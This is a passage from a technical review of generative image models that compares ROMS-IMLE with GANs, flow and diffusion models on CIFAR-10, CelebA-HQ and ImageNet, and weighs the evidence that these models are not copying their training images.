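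The scores also depend on the software that computes them. In the tests of GAN mappers, which used a different evaluation pipeline, StyleGAN2-ADA has a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.685 on CIFAR-10. If that recall were comparable with the table above, ROMS-IMLE's lead over the best GAN would shrink from 0.26 to about 0.12. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues warn that the two pipelines differ slightly in their feature extractor, reference statistics and image preprocessing. They don't report any model's recall under both pipelines, so one can't tell how much of StyleGAN2-ADA's advantage over StyleGAN-XL comes from the software. StyleSwin's scores on CelebA-HQ give a rough idea of how large such shifts might be. Vashist and Li report an FID of 5.32, a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.39, while the other paper reports 7.99, 0.63 and 0.36. Shifts of that size wouldn't reverse IMLE's lead on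 faces.

### ImageNet

On ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, the lead disappears. Vashist and Li report:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Passes | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROMS-IMLE | 310 | 1 | 4.16 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| ROMS-IMLE, poor samples rejected | 310 | 1 | 2.56 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| StyleGAN-XL, "with truncation" | 166 | 1 | 2.45 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| StyleGAN-XL, "without truncation" | 166 | 1 | 6.28 | 0.92 | 0.26 |
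| iMeanFlow | 610 | 1 | 1.72 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| DiT-XL/2 (diffusion) | 675 | 250 | 2.27 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

Truncation keeps a GAN's latent codes close to their average, which normally raises precision and lowers recall, so the labels on the two StyleGAN-XL rows are probably swapped. Either way, a GAN with about half as many parameters as ROMS-IMLE matches its recall with slightly better precision and FID, and the flow model iMeanFlow has considerably higher recall.

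An objective designed for coverage has no advantage here. One plausible reason is that Vashist and Li match compressed representations on ImageNet instead of using a perceptual distance, and small differences between these representations may be a less reliable measure of how similar two images look. Rejecting poor samples isn't the cause, since recall is no lower with rejection than without it.

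Capacity is another possible explanation. ROMS-IMLE has about 2,200 parameters per training image on CIFAR-10 and 4,600 on CelebA-HQ, but only about 240 on ImageNet. A model with so few parameters per image can't generate a sample close to every training image, and its robust loss gives little weight to the images it misses by a wide margin. But capacity alone can't explain why StyleGAN-XL does equally well with a smaller network.

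On ImageNet, ROMS-IMLE loses its lead in both precision and recall. This would be expected if its high scores on the smaller datasets came partly from samples very close to individual training images, which becomes impossible with 1.28 million of them. Underfitting or a worse distance function would have the same effect. Training ROMS-IMLE on ImageNet subsets of different sizes, with the same distance function, would help separate these explanations.

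### Looking for copies

Vashist and Li checked for copying by showing, for each of a set of generated faces, the eight most similar CelebA-HQ training images according to CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The generated faces look clearly different from all of their neighbours, which makes wholesale copying unlikely. But a small set of pictures is weak evidence against a low rate of copying. If 5% of a generator's output were copies, ten random samples would include none 60% of the time. The search would find an exact copy, because its distance is zero under any features, but CLIP might rank a copy with a new background or altered colours below a different person who fits the same caption.

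Vashist and Li's second piece of evidence is that interpolating in a straight line between two latent codes gives a series of plausible faces that change smoothly. They take this as a sign that the generator learned a coherent mapping instead of memorising its data. Smooth change rules out a generator that jumps abruptly from one training image to the next, but not one that reproduces training faces at many codes and morphs between them elsewhere. The plausibility of the faces halfway is better evidence, because a crude blend of two photographs usually has double outlines.

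For the small datasets, Vashist and colleagues use a "visual recall" test, which takes a training image and displays the samples closest to it. RS-IMLE's samples are closer than the GANs' and differ from the training image in details such as the hair colour of a face, the jaw of a skull or the tilt of a cat's head. This is good evidence that the model hasn't dropped those images, but no evidence against copying, since a generator that stored each training image and applied small changes would also do very well.

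In 2018, IMLE had better Parzen scores than a GAN on both digits and faces. The scores used held-out test images, so copying the training set wouldn't have helped. This is limited evidence, however, because the measure closely resembles IMLE's own loss and the GAN was an early one.

A more direct test would use the IMLE loss to compare how far training images and test images are, on average, from their nearest sample in a large generated pool. Similar distances would mean that coverage extends beyond the training set, while much smaller distances for training images would mean that the model had fitted them individually. The nearest-neighbour criterion that Bonnaire and colleagues used for diffusion models could provide an estimate of the rate of copying. The papers on ROMS-IMLE and the recursive mapper report neither measurement.
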